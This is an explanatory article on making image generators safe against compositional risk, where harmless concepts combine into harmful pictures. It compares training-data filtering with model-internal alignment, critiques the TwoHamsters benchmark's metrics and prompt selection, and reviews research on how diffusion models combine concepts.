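# Data filtering and model-internal alignment as ways to make image generators safe

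## How an image generator works and where safety measures can act

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the generator inside ChatGPT. Their makers try to keep them from drawing things such as gore, hate imagery or sexual images of children. Most of the tools for this assume that somebody can point at the harmful thing in the picture, but sometimes the harm comes from a combination of things that are harmless separately. A syringe is ordinary in a picture of a clinic, as is white powder in a picture of a bakery, but a syringe next to white powder looks like drug use. Similarly, a child at an arcade game may look to viewers like a child gambling.

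Compositional risk is the risk that concepts which are each acceptable alone form a harmful picture together. A concept here is an object, attribute, kind of person or style that a picture can show. In April 2026, the paper TwoHamsters, which presents a benchmark (a standard set of test prompts) for this risk, formally named it Multi-Concept Compositional Unsafety (MCCU). It argued that filtering data cannot stop MCCU and that safety work should change how the model combines concepts. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what counts as filtering and on which part of the generator a safeguard acts on.

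### From captioned images to a finished picture

A developer starts with a training set, a large collection of images with captions. The training sets for the best-known generators contain billions of images (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*), so checking them all by hand would be extremely expensive.

The generator itself usually has three parts. The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the image. The autoencoder compresses pictures into smaller grids of numbers, mainly to save computing time, and expands such grids back into pixels. The backbone turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by the text encoder's output. In the early Stable Diffusion models, the backbone is a type of network called a U-Net. In many newer generators, it is a transformer, the same type of network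 that runs chatbots.

The backbone learns to draw by repairing damaged pictures. Suppose x is a compressed training image and z is a grid of random noise of the same size. The training program picks a number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·z

The backbone receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoded caption, and must predict z − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. The program measures the error and slightly adjusts the backbone's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the network computes) to reduce it. This method is called rectified flow. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used it in *No Safe Dose* to train a generator with a 1.2-billion-weight backbone for 100,000 steps of 256 images each. Older diffusion models typically predict only the noise, but the idea is the same.

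To generate a new image, the program runs the repair on pure noise, a process called denoising. It starts at t = 1, takes the backbone's prediction, and moves a small step in the opposite direction, repeating this until t reaches 0, typically dozens of times. The encoded prompt is an input at every step, which is how the word "syringe" in a prompt leads to a syringe in the image. The autoencoder then expands the result into the finished image.

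Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and a user who doesn't get the picture they want can try again. If one attempt yields a harmful picture with probability r, then n independent attempts yield at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. Creţu and colleagues use this formula to express how hard a generator is to misuse. If a safeguard works nineteen times out of twenty, r is 5%, and a user who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting a harmful picture.

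The backbone can draw a syringe beside white powder without a training picture that shows them together. It can learn syringes from pictures of clinics and powder from pictures of bakeries, and a prompt that names both will steer it towards both. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. People want it in a generator because it also makes harmless new combinations possible, such as a teapot on the moon. Newer models tend to be better at it, and the TwoHamsters measurements suggest that they draw harmful combinations more readily for the same reason.

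Training all three parts is expensive, so developers usually take a ready-made text encoder and autoencoder, freeze their weights, and train only the backbone from scratch. This matters for safety because the text encoder keeps associations from its own earlier training, and even thorough cleaning of the image collection doesn't remove them.

### Where a safety measure can act

There are five points on this path where a developer can step in.

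| Point on the path | What the developer does there | Model-internal? |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Removes images before the model learns from them | No |
| Text encoder | Retrains the encoder, or picks a safety-aligned one | Yes |
| Backbone weights | Edits the network or trains it further | Yes |
| Prompt check | Runs a separate classifier that can refuse the request | No |
| Image check | Runs a separate classifier that can withhold the finished picture | No |

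Model-internal alignment is any change to the generator's weights or text encoder meant to stop harmful output. The best-known form applied to the backbone is concept erasure, which edits a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. Combination erasure aims only to stop the model from drawing certain concepts together, while leaving it able to draw each alone. A developer can also continue training the backbone so that it responds differently to unsafe prompts.

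Removing training images also changes the model's weights, because the backbone learns from a different collection. It is still useful to separate data filtering from model-internal methods, because filtering leaves the training procedure alone and the dispute is largely about which of the two deserves the effort. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues list, falls between model-internal methods and outside checks. It steers the denoising steps away from unsafe content during generation but leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't model-internal by the definition above.

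Commercial services combine several of these measures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for one of the company's 2026 generators, describes safety classifiers that reduce harmful material in the training data and a language-model check that can refuse a request before it reaches the generator. A separate monitor model then checks the text and any uploaded images, and checks the finished picture before the user gets it. Checking uploaded images matters for compositional risk because someone can upload a harmless photo of a syringe and ask for white powder next to it.

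The card lists no edit to the generator's weights among these layers, which may be typical. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of research on large-model safety, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, that online image services rarely consider concept erasure and related methods, because these are not comprehensive, scale poorly and often make harmless pictures worse. Checks outside the generator don't affect picture quality, but they rely on large labelled datasets and often struggle with kinds of harm absent from their training.

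A company that runs its own service can apply safety measures at all five points. But anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever runs it can leave out the prompt check and the image check. Its developer therefore has to rely on the training set, the text encoder and the backbone. Friedrich and colleagues use this argument to support measures at training time. They also warn that developers must commit to a text encoder early. The backbone learns to work with the numbers that particular encoder produces, so the encoder is hard to swap later. Some newer designs have no separate encoder.

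### What "data filtering" means

Creţu and colleagues note that neither policy documents nor academic papers have an agreed definition of data filtering. In the argument over compositional risk, the term covers at least three practices, which the syringe example distinguishes fairly well.

Data filtering most naturally means removing harmful images from the training set. For example, a developer can use a classifier to find pictures of drug use and then delete them. Pictures of clinics and bakeries stay, so the model still learns what syringes and white powder look like.

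Component filtering goes further by removing one part of a dangerous combination from the training set, even though that part is harmless alone. For example, it might remove every syringe, including the ones in vaccination posters. If the removal is complete, the backbone has no syringe to combine with the powder. However, the generator also loses the ability to draw an ordinary object, and sometimes much more. Creţu and colleagues recount an experiment in which Nichol and colleagues removed all people from a training set. The resulting model could no longer draw any pictures of people, problematic or otherwise.

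The third practice, content filtering, leaves the generator's training set unchanged. A classifier outside the generator checks the prompt or the finished image. This is also called filtering, and even specialists use the terms loosely. Yang and colleagues, for example, classify prompt rejection as "post-generation content moderation", although a rejected prompt never produces an image.

Training-data filtering, in what follows, covers only the removal of images from the training set before the model learns from them, with component filtering as its more drastic form. (Developers also throw out tiny images and ones with useless captions. That is quality control and has no bearing on which concepts the model can draw.)

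These distinctions matter because evidence about one practice is of little use in judging another. If a content filter passes a picture of a syringe and white powder, probably because its classifier learned from nudity and gore, that does not show what the generator would have drawn after training on a cleaner collection. Similarly, a study in which developers delete pictures of drug use cannot establish what would happen if they deleted pictures of syringes.

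### Who holds which position

The first version of the TwoHamsters paper, from April 2026, described safeguards based on data filtering as "fundamentally inadequate" against compositional risk. It called for a shift to "logic-oriented alignment", a form of model-internal alignment that blocks harmful combinations but leaves the model able to draw each part separately. Such a generator would still draw a clinic and a bakery, for example, but would not put a syringe beside powder.

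In a later version of the same paper, the researchers make a milder claim, that future alignment should "not merely" be data-centric and must have the logic-oriented ability as well. A developer who accepts this claim should keep filtering and add that ability, whereas the first version gives developers reason to stop spending money on filtering.

The experiments fit the later wording better. TwoHamsters measures how often finished generators that other people had trained draw harmful combinations. It also tests content filters on the resulting images, and concept erasure and a few simpler methods on one generator, SDXL. It does not train the same generator twice, once on a filtered collection and once on an unfiltered one. The results therefore count against existing content filters and concept erasure, while the paper's claim about training data is an inference from how the harm comes about,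 though it may well be a good one. The results don't favour changing the model over filtering its data, because concept erasure is itself a model-internal method. The later version offers no working method for logic-oriented alignment, which is only a goal for now.

Friedrich and colleagues trained one generator design on collections that differed in their share of unsafe images. Cleaner collections led to fewer unsafe pictures, with 16.6% of outputs unsafe after full filtering, compared with 26.4% for the most contaminated set. A safety-aligned text encoder reduced the share of unsafe outputs further. They conclude that data curation and encoder choice are "complementary and effective", but that neither makes a model safe on its own. The experiment covered unsafe images in general, not harmful combinations in particular.

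On the diagnosis they are closer to the TwoHamsters researchers than one might expect. What remains after filtering points, in their view, to the backbone and its capacity to compose unsafe content out of training images that are safe one by one. They part ways over what to do about it: Friedrich and colleagues want several layers, with filtering as the cheap first one. (Friedrich is affiliated with Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX generators and supplied computing for the study. The company has a stake in the question, although a finding that filtering leaves a large remainder is hardly a flattering one for the industry.)

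The child-safety organisations also start from compositional generalisation, and they recommend more filtering. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, wrote its guidelines with All Tech Is Human, an organisation that works on responsible technology. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) warns that some models can combine adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children, even if they never trained on abuse material. It therefore recommends that developers of open-source models do their best to keep children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content, and it rates the expected impact "significant", the higher of its two grades. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, commits to the Safety by Design principles in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) repeated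 that removing abuse material from training data "isn't enough", and said that more companies need a plan for models that can combine the two kinds of content.

The same fact about generators supports two opposite pieces of advice, mostly because Thorn is considering component filtering in a case where it looks practical. A developer can arguably release a useful open model that has never trained on pornography. It is much harder to imagine a general-purpose model trained without images of syringes, flour, children or arcade games, and many harmful combinations consist of parts like these.

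Creţu and colleagues tested the effect of removing images of children from training sets, using a harmless stand-in task, drawing a child wearing glasses. They concluded that current methods give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight models, the type for which Thorn recommends this measure.

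## Define a harmful combination and measure how often it is drawn

To compare filtering with changes to the model, a developer has to define a harmful combination and measure how often a generator draws one. TwoHamsters is probably the most detailed attempt at this yet. It reports as its main result that FLUX.1, an open-weight generator from Black Forest Labs, drew the harmful combination for more than 98% of the prompts. That figure depends on both FLUX.1 and how the researchers picked the prompts.

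### When harmless parts make a harmful picture

The definition of MCCU has two conditions. Let c₁, …, cₙ be the concepts that a prompt names. Let G be the generator, so that G(c₁) is its picture of the first concept alone and G(c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ) is its picture of all of them in one scene. Let S be a judgement of a picture, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The concepts form a harmful combination if

S(G(cᵢ)) = 1 for every i from 1 to n, and S(G(c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ)) = 0.

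For the syringe and the white powder, n is 2. The first condition rules out prompts such as a mutilated body in a garden, because the body would be unacceptable in any setting. The second condition applies to the finished picture, so if the generator leaves out the powder and draws only a syringe, no harm has occurred. The definition does not specify S, so somebody has to decide which pictures are unsafe, and many of the doubts about the benchmark concern that decision.

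Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave a similar definition a year earlier in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. They describe a combination as a conjunction c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₖ and attach a theme to it, such as underage drinking. Their formal definition omits the condition that each concept is safe alone, although their examples meet it. They add that many combinations lead to the same theme, so a developer who blocks "kids drink wine" but not "boys drink beer" hasn't dealt with underage drinking.

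TwoHamsters tests only pairs, although its definition of a harmful combination also covers larger sets. One of its examples is an Asian person with thick glasses and a calculator, which together make up a stereotype. The researchers expect larger sets to be harder to detect because each element contributes less to the harm, but they don't measure this.

### Fifty-one pairs and twenty thousand prompts

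The 51 pairs fall into six categories. The largest is hate speech and discrimination, with 14 pairs, many of them racist or religious stereotypes (a Black person with watermelon). Violence and physical harm has 12 pairs (a mask and a bank). Regulated goods and restricted activities has 9, including the syringe with white powder and the child at an arcade. Another 8 concern societal harm and public crisis (flames and a school), 5 are sexual, mostly by innuendo (a banana and milk), and 3 concern harassment and defamation (Elon Musk and a trash can).

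To get prompts for these pairs, the researchers searched existing datasets and had a language model write more. For each pair, the language model wrote one prompt combining the two concepts and one for each concept alone. Each time, it was given a random style instruction, such as "cinematic" or "technical blueprint", to vary the prompts. The researchers used a blocklist to remove prompts with openly violent or criminal words, because the harm was supposed to come from combining the concepts. This gave more than 100,000 candidate prompts.

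The researchers then discarded near-duplicates and used FLUX.1 to generate images from the rest. They kept a prompt only if both concepts were recognisable in the combined picture, about as clearly as in pictures of each concept alone. Two reviewers checked the remaining prompts and removed roughly 5%. The first version of the benchmark had about 17,500 prompts in ten categories, and the later one has about 20,000 in six.

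Three expert annotators checked the dataset, with an agreement score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. According to the paper's ethics statement, the authors did all the manual annotation themselves. This spared outsiders from looking at disturbing pictures, but it also means that the same people chose the pairs and judged whether they were harmful.

Thirteen generators produce too many images to check by hand, so a classifier called MCCU-ViT counts the harmful combinations. It consists of a ready-made image encoder with three small networks on top. Two of them each identify one of the concepts, and the third assigns a risk category. In the first version, the third network was right only about 80% of the time, compared with more than 98% for the other two. A later version therefore gives priority to the concept networks. When both identify their concepts with high confidence, the classifier looks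 up the pair in the benchmark's list and assigns the harm recorded there.

### Why weak models look safe

TwoHamsters reports three rates. The alignment rate, A, is the share of pictures in which all the requested concepts appear. ("Alignment" here only means that the picture matches the prompt.) Let H be the share of prompts that yield a picture with all the concepts and the harm. The other two rates are then

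MDR = 1 − H and CMDR = 1 − H/A.

The defence rate (MDR) is the share of all prompts that didn't lead to a harmful combination. The conditional defence rate (CMDR) is the share of safe pictures among those that contain all the concepts.

In the later version, FLUX.1 has an alignment rate of 99.35% and an MDR of 1.57%. H is therefore 98.43%, and CMDR is 1 − 98.43/99.35, or about 0.93%. SD-v1.4, a Stable Diffusion model from 2022, has an MDR of 58.54%, which looks far better. But its alignment rate is only 48.59%, so its CMDR is 1 − 41.46/48.59, or about 14.7%. The difference is easier to see in whole pictures, with one picture per prompt:

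| Outcome for 1,000 prompts | FLUX.1 | SD-v1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one concept is missing | 7 | 514 |
| All concepts appear, and the picture is safe | 9 | 71 |
| All concepts appear, and the picture is harmful | 984 | 415 |

MDR counts the first two rows as successes. SD-v1.4 therefore has 585 successes, but in 514 of them it failed to draw what the prompt asked for. A syringe without powder is harmless, but the model would have been just as likely to leave out the moon when asked for a teapot with a moon.

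This kind of safety also becomes much less reliable with repeated attempts. If every prompt had the same 41% chance of producing the harm with SD-v1.4, at least one of four attempts would produce it about 88% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because some prompts are less likely to produce the harm than others.

CMDR reduces the gap between the two models from 57 percentage points to about 14. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that older models often place two objects in a picture without relating them, so that the syringe lies in one corner and the powder in another. The classifier may also assign lower confidence to poor-quality pictures.

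CMDR has its own limitation for commercial services, because it excludes prompts that the service refuses. These prompts produce no picture, so they raise MDR. Judging a whole service requires both numbers and the refusal rate.

### What the thirteen generators drew

Ten of the thirteen generators take only text. The paper's first version gives the following figures for them, along with a utility score for each model's performance on harmless material.

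| Generator | Type of backbone | Utility score | MDR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-v1.4 | U-Net | 89.21 | 40.91 |
| SD-v1.5 | U-Net | 89.55 | 41.00 |
| SD-v2.1 | U-Net | 93.36 | 29.54 |
| SDXL | U-Net | 95.86 | 16.64 |
| Playground v2.5 | U-Net | 97.10 | 10.29 |
| PixArt-α | Transformer | 98.14 | 11.34 |
| SD-v3.5 | Transformer | 98.05 | 3.45 |
| CogView4 | Transformer | 98.38 | 3.28 |
| FLUX.1 | Transformer | 99.56 | 0.48 |
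| Janus-Pro | Transformer | 90.90 | 19.01 |

Models that are better at drawing ordinary pictures draw the harmful combination more often. This seems to depend on ability and have little to do with the type of network, since Janus-Pro is a transformer but has a low utility score and an MDR close to SDXL's.

The researchers call this a dilemma between following instructions and safety. They also examined FLUX.1 with attention maps, which show which parts of a picture the network associates with a given word. The maps highlighted the right regions for "cotton" and "beer", but for words naming the harm, they missed the objects that together create it. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't understand what the combination means. A few maps are weak evidence, but the conclusion is plausible because the backbone learns by repairing damaged pictures, and this training doesn't penalise it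 for a picture's social meaning.

Another benchmark, *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested eight open generators on 6,432 risky prompts, drew two pictures for each, and counted a prompt as risky if at least one of its pictures was risky. SD-v1.4 reached 79.0%, FLUX.1 88.9% and Stable Diffusion 3 92.3%, and they also conclude that stronger models tend to be riskier. SD-v1.4 is much closer to the newer models here than in TwoHamsters, probably because most of these prompts name the risky thing outright. A keyword list recognises 92.9% of them, although Zhang and colleagues built the list from the same prompts, which inflates the figure. Even an old generator can draw one risky object, but it falls far behind newer ones when it has to combine two harmless objects.

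Zhang and colleagues also found that PixArt-α produced explicit pornography for only 20.8% of the relevant prompts, compared with 92.8% for weapons and conflict. Because the model could draw difficult scenes, they infer that its developers had deliberately restricted it. FLUX.1 shows no such drop in the first version of TwoHamsters, where its MDR is between zero and 2.16% in all ten categories.

TwoHamsters draws a stronger conclusion from its category results than they support. Averaged over the ten models, MDR was 8.81% for harassment, 11.09% for hate and 21.85% for sexual content. The paper takes this as a sign that developers have concentrated on visible hazards such as nudity and neglected harms that depend on social meaning. However, the highest average, 23.64%, was for humiliation, a category made up largely of insults to religions, such as a mosque with a pig. These insults depend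 on social meaning about as much as harassment does.

The averages also come mostly from the older models, whose scores differ widely between categories, so they may largely reflect which scenes those models could draw. The scores for single pairs suggest the same. In the later version, flames at Notre-Dame have an average MDR near zero, while flames at a school are among the best-defended pairs. Developers across the industry are unlikely to have trained their models to avoid only flames at a school.

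CogView4's MDR was 18.45% for political content and below 6% in every other category. The political category had only two pairs, both with famous men. The model may have a restriction on public figures, or it may just draw poor likenesses, and MDR would not distinguish between the two.

### Generators that also take pictures

The other three generators in the later version are multimodal systems, which accept pictures as well as text. OpenAI's GPT-image-2 has a CMDR of 4.22% when the request is text, 22.76% when it combines pictures the user supplies, and 26.90% when it edits one. So when all the concepts appear, about 96% of its pictures are harmful for text requests and about 73% for edits.

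These figures suggest that a capable generator need not behave like FLUX.1. GPT-image-2 presumably follows instructions at least as well, yet its conditional defence rate is several times higher. That rate is still poor, and it doesn't show which of OpenAI's safeguards account for the difference. One explanation for the gap between text and editing is that an edit keeps most of the original photo, so the added object may appear in a scene that still looks innocent.

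*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order for another OpenAI system, GPT-5. The study gave multimodal models the same harmful target in different forms, including a plain text request and an "image composition" task that joined two harmless-looking pictures with a harmless-looking instruction. GPT-5 produced harmful pictures in 26.4% of the text cases, 29.0% of the editing cases and 34.8% of the composition cases.

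The two results can both be right. Lee and colleagues built each scenario around something that breaks a content policy, which a safeguard can detect more easily when a single text request describes it. TwoHamsters keeps words for such content out of its text prompts, so a safeguard has less to detect in the text. The rates also differ because Lee and colleagues count refusals as safe outcomes, while CMDR ignores them.

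Several open models in *UniSAFE* showed the opposite pattern. OmniGen2's share of harmful pictures fell from 55.8% with text to 26.1% with composition, and UniWorld-V1's fell from 59.6% to 28.5%. Both models scored lower than GPT-5 on composition, probably because they are worse at combining pictures rather than because they are safer. Lee and colleagues add a "self-awareness score", which compares an outside judge's verdict on each output with the model's own. The score is meant to separate models that are safe from models that fail to follow the instruction.

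### How far the numbers can carry

The researchers dropped the prompts for which FLUX.1 failed to draw both concepts, so its alignment rate on the benchmark was almost guaranteed to be near 100%. The measured gap between FLUX.1 and the other models is therefore probably too large. This doesn't undermine the general finding about newer generators, because SD-v3.5 and CogView4 didn't benefit from the selection and still had MDRs below 4%.

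Selecting prompts in this way is common. Zhang and colleagues kept prompts only if pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1 showed the intended risk. According to *InGuard* (2026), a paper on a safeguard for image generators, the Six-CD benchmark keeps a prompt only if at least four of five pictures are unsafe. This makes sense for testing a safeguard, because if a generator almost always produces harmful pictures without it, any improvement must come from the safeguard. But the benchmark can't then be used to estimate how often ordinary users would get a harmful picture.

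The classifier is a more serious worry. The researchers trained MCCU-ViT on the benchmark's own data, and it catches 99.49% of the harmful pictures in the benchmark's test set. They also compared its scores with three experts' ratings on a five-point scale. The correlation was 0.83 for 500 pictures from TwoHamsters, but only 0.49 for 500 pictures from HarmfulCmb, the dataset that Nie and colleagues made. On HarmfulCmb, the classifier's scores therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings. The later version of the paper concludes that MCCU-ViT can replace human annotators. That may be roughly true for the 51 pairs, but a correlation of 0.49 is too low to rely on for new combinations.

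If the lookup step in the first version assigns the harm whenever the classifier finds both concepts, a child playing pinball counts as a child gambling. Hardly any picture can then contain both concepts and be classified as safe, so a CMDR near zero is partly a result of the method. The later version says only that the classifier combines the outputs of its three networks, which may be a less rigid rule.

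The two versions also report different MDRs for the same models. FLUX.1's rose from 0.48% in the first to 1.57% in the second, and SD-v1.4's rose from 40.91% to 58.54%. SD-v1.4's weights haven't changed since 2022, so the prompts, the categories or the way of judging must account for the difference. The highest- and lowest-ranked models are the same in both versions, but the figures aren't directly comparable.

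Some pairs in TwoHamsters are clearly harmful, such as a knife and a cat or a Black person and a gorilla. Others are harmful only on a particular reading, such as a meteor and the Earth, a sandstorm and a city, playing cards and chips, or a student with a worn-out backpack. Most people would see nothing wrong with many of these pictures. The pair of an Asian person and a mathematical formula can express a stereotype, but a generator that refused to draw it couldn't draw an Asian mathematician at work. The researchers acknowledge that such harms depend on culture and change over time. A perfect score on TwoHamsters therefore wouldn't be desirable for every product, and a developer should pick out the pairs its own rules forbid and look at those separately.

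The benchmark is also little help in testing whether a safeguard blocks harmless images. Its harmless prompts name one concept at a time, so they can show that a model still draws syringes and white powder separately, but not whether it draws them together in a harmless scene, such as the kitchen table of a baker with diabetes. *InGuard* makes the related criticism that most safety benchmarks release only risky prompts, and that the harmless prompts in Six-CD don't target cases close to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

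*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows why such controls are useful. It covers sets of pictures that are each harmless but together suggest something harmful. The dataset has 1,434 harmful sets in seven categories and an equal number of safe ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught only about 16% of the harmful sets in the test portion. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94%, but it also flagged about a third of the safe sets.

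### Other benchmarks a developer could use

HarmfulCmb is the dataset most similar to TwoHamsters. It has 100 combinations for each of ten themes, including underage drinking, drink-driving and smoking in pregnancy. Nie and colleagues had ChatGPT propose the combinations, drew them with Stable Diffusion, and kept those whose pictures people recognised as showing the harm. The combinations often include an action. "Kids drink wine" is harder to read innocently than the TwoHamsters pair of a child and a wine bottle, which could show a family dinner. People also judge the results, with 495 pictures per theme for each method tested, so the results don't depend on a classifier's accuracy. However, the main tests used SD v1.5, which often fails to draw combinations in the first place.

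The newer *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a different kind of hidden harm: pictures that are harmful because of what they enable, such as a forged record or a diagram that makes a dangerous procedure easier to follow. At least four of five reviewers had to approve each of its 669 prompts, but no generator had to draw them successfully first, which avoids the screening problem in TwoHamsters. Three AI models score the pictures, and on a sample of 300 their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.89 to 0.94.

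The eleven generators tested refused only 2.45% of requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but its pictures also scored highest for how fully they showed the requested harm, at 4.93 out of 5. Wan 2.7 Image refused 0.45% and had the lowest harm score, 3.68, but it was also the worst at matching the prompt. GPT Image 2 would therefore rank as the safest generator by refusal rate alone and the least safe by harm score alone.

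| Benchmark | Harm it covers | Size | How prompts got in | Who judges the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoHamsters | Pairs of harmless concepts | 51 pairs, about 20,000 prompts | FLUX.1 had to draw both concepts | A classifier trained on the benchmark |
| HarmfulCmb (Nie and colleagues) | Harmless concepts grouped by theme | 10 themes, 1,000 combinations | Stable Diffusion had to draw the harm | People |
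| T2I-RiskyPrompt (Zhang and colleagues) | Mostly risks that the prompt names | 6,432 prompts | Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1 had to draw the risk | An AI model that receives a description of the risk |
| UniSAFE (Lee and colleagues) | Harm from text, pictures or both | 6,802 cases | An AI model wrote them and experts reviewed them | Three AI models |
| FVH-Bench (Zhu and colleagues) | What a picture enables | 669 prompts | Four of five reviewers had to approve | Three AI models |

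TwoHamsters and HarmfulCmb are the two relevant benchmarks for compositional risk in a text-only generator, and they complement each other fairly well. TwoHamsters has hundreds of prompts for a typical pair of concepts, which helps show whether a safeguard holds when the wording changes. HarmfulCmb has far more combinations, so it can show whether the safeguard also works on combinations the developer didn't think of. A developer who uses either should have people check a sample of the pictures and add some innocent scenes that contain the same concepts.

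## Judge whether filtering can reach harmful combinations at all

The case against filtering rests on the claim that a generator can draw a syringe beside white powder even after its developer has deleted every such picture from the training set. Outsiders can't check this for most well-known generators, because the training sets are secret and may have included the combination. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, avoided this problem by using a generator with a known training set of Flickr photos. The generator drew a cow jumping over a candlestick, which no picture in the set showed.

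The cow example proves that generators can produce combinations missing from their training data. But if they succeed only some of the time, filtering may still prevent some harmful combinations. Researchers have mostly studied this question with much simpler pictures, because they can then control exactly what the generator is trained on.

### How a generator combines things it learned separately

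Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small generators on 5,000 pictures of single shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight kinds. The training set included only the large red circle and the three kinds that differ from it in one property. The generators received three numbers instead of a written prompt, so errors in a text encoder couldn't affect the results.

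It learned the missing kinds in order of their distance from the training set. Those one property away from a training example came right at around the 20th pass through the data. The small blue triangle, two properties away, came right at around the 40th, and quite suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple model. Suppose a picture needs n separate abilities, and the generator has a chance p of acquiring each one at every training step. After t steps, the chance that it has all of them is

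P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

If a generator has a 50% chance of having each of three independent abilities, it has a 12.5% chance of having all three. At 90% each, the chance is 73%. A weak generator can therefore look unable to draw a combination when it is only moderately bad at drawing the parts.

Figures for real generators roughly fit this. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the TwoHamsters paper, reports that SD-v1.4 draws a single requested concept 83% of the time. If two concepts succeeded independently, both would appear in 69% of pictures, but they appear together in only 49%. This old model is therefore worse at combining concepts than its single-concept results would suggest. FLUX.1 shows no such loss, although the researchers used it to select the prompts.

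Okawa and colleagues also found a case in which a generator failed to combine concepts. When the only small shapes in the training set were blue triangles, the generator didn't separate size from shape, and drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on some of the missing kinds of image didn't fix this. So a generator's training images have to show a concept without the things it usually appears with before the generator can combine it with something new. Any large collection of web images easily meets this condition for syringes and flour.

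There is also some theory about when separately learned parts fit together. At each denoising step, the backbone's prediction amounts to an estimate of the score, the direction in which a small change makes the noisy picture more probable. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, studied what happens when one adds up the scores for several concepts:

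s = s_b + (s₁ − s_b) + … + (s_k − s_b)

Here s_b is the score for an empty background and s₁ to s_k are the scores for the k concepts, so each bracket holds the change that one concept makes to the background score. They count the result as correct if each concept's features have the same distribution in the combined pictures as in that concept's own pictures. They proved that the sum achieves this when each concept changes its own set of pixels and leaves the other pixels looking like background. A syringe at one end of a table and powder at the other come close to meeting this condition.

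The theory explains why, on a grey background, yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. Yellow differs from grey mainly in the image's blue channel, and the sum works only with colours that leave this channel looking like the background. The sum also often produced no objects at all when the researchers replaced the empty background with pictures that already had one object at a random place.

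This applies to adding several predictions together, whereas a user's prompt goes whole to a single generator. Bradley's later paper therefore tested whether a single generator learns such a structure by itself. The training pictures showed one to three simple solids, and the generator received their locations. It then had to draw more objects than it had seen together. A generator that received the locations as a grid sometimes succeeded with up to seven objects. Another, with the same design and training pictures, received them as a list and never succeeded with more than three. A third, which received the location of only one object per picture, reached two.

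The successful generator differed from the others in what each region of the picture depended on. Near a requested location, its early denoising steps responded to that location and largely ignored the rest. In the failing generators, a region responded to several distant conditions or to none. Bradley proved that this locality is equivalent to a picture distribution that splits into independent parts:

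p(x | c₁, …, c_k) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | c₁) · … · p(x_k | c_k)

where x₁ is the region that condition c₁ controls, and x₀ is everything that no condition controls. Bradley then rebuilt both failing generators so that each region could depend only on nearby conditions. With the same training pictures, both now reached nine objects, which is good evidence that locality causes the success.

The evidence is weaker in SDXL. When a prompt placed a dog, a horse and a cat in different parts of the picture, each word influenced all regions about equally, and SDXL rarely put the three animals in the right places. Its internal activations separated animals, foods and art styles somewhat better than the pixels did, which may be why it can generate a cat in watercolour. Bradley considers these results only suggestive.

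If locality does matter in large generators, some harmful combinations should be harder to generate than others. A syringe only has to lie near the powder, so the model can generate each part of the picture independently. A scene whose harm depends on exactly how two people touch or face each other should be harder, because the model has to coordinate the two figures.

### How many combinations a generator has to see

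Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, separated the number of pictures from the number of different combinations in them, since the two usually grow together. They trained generators from scratch on simple computer-drawn images of 64 by 64 pixels, using four shapes and eight colours to give 32 combinations. They fixed the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 pictures and varied how many of the 32 combinations appeared.

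The generator drew combinations left out of training more accurately when it was trained on more combinations, even though each one then had fewer pictures. Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. When trained on three quarters of the combinations and 10,000 pictures, the generator drew every missing combination correctly.

Other pairs of properties mostly followed the same pattern, though some were much harder:

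| Properties combined | Property scored | Accuracy on missing combinations after training on 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100.0% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

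Shape and count never improved, and in most of those pictures the objects touched and merged into one. Results at low coverage also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for count at 25% coverage.

In the test most relevant to filtering, Sethi and colleagues counted how many colours each shape had appeared in during training. With two colours per shape, accuracy on the combinations missing from training was near 40%. With four, it was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. A filter that removes every picture of a syringe beside white powder still leaves syringes beside nurses, vials and oranges. A common object probably appears with hundreds of other things in a web collection, so removing one pairing should do little to stop a model from generating it.

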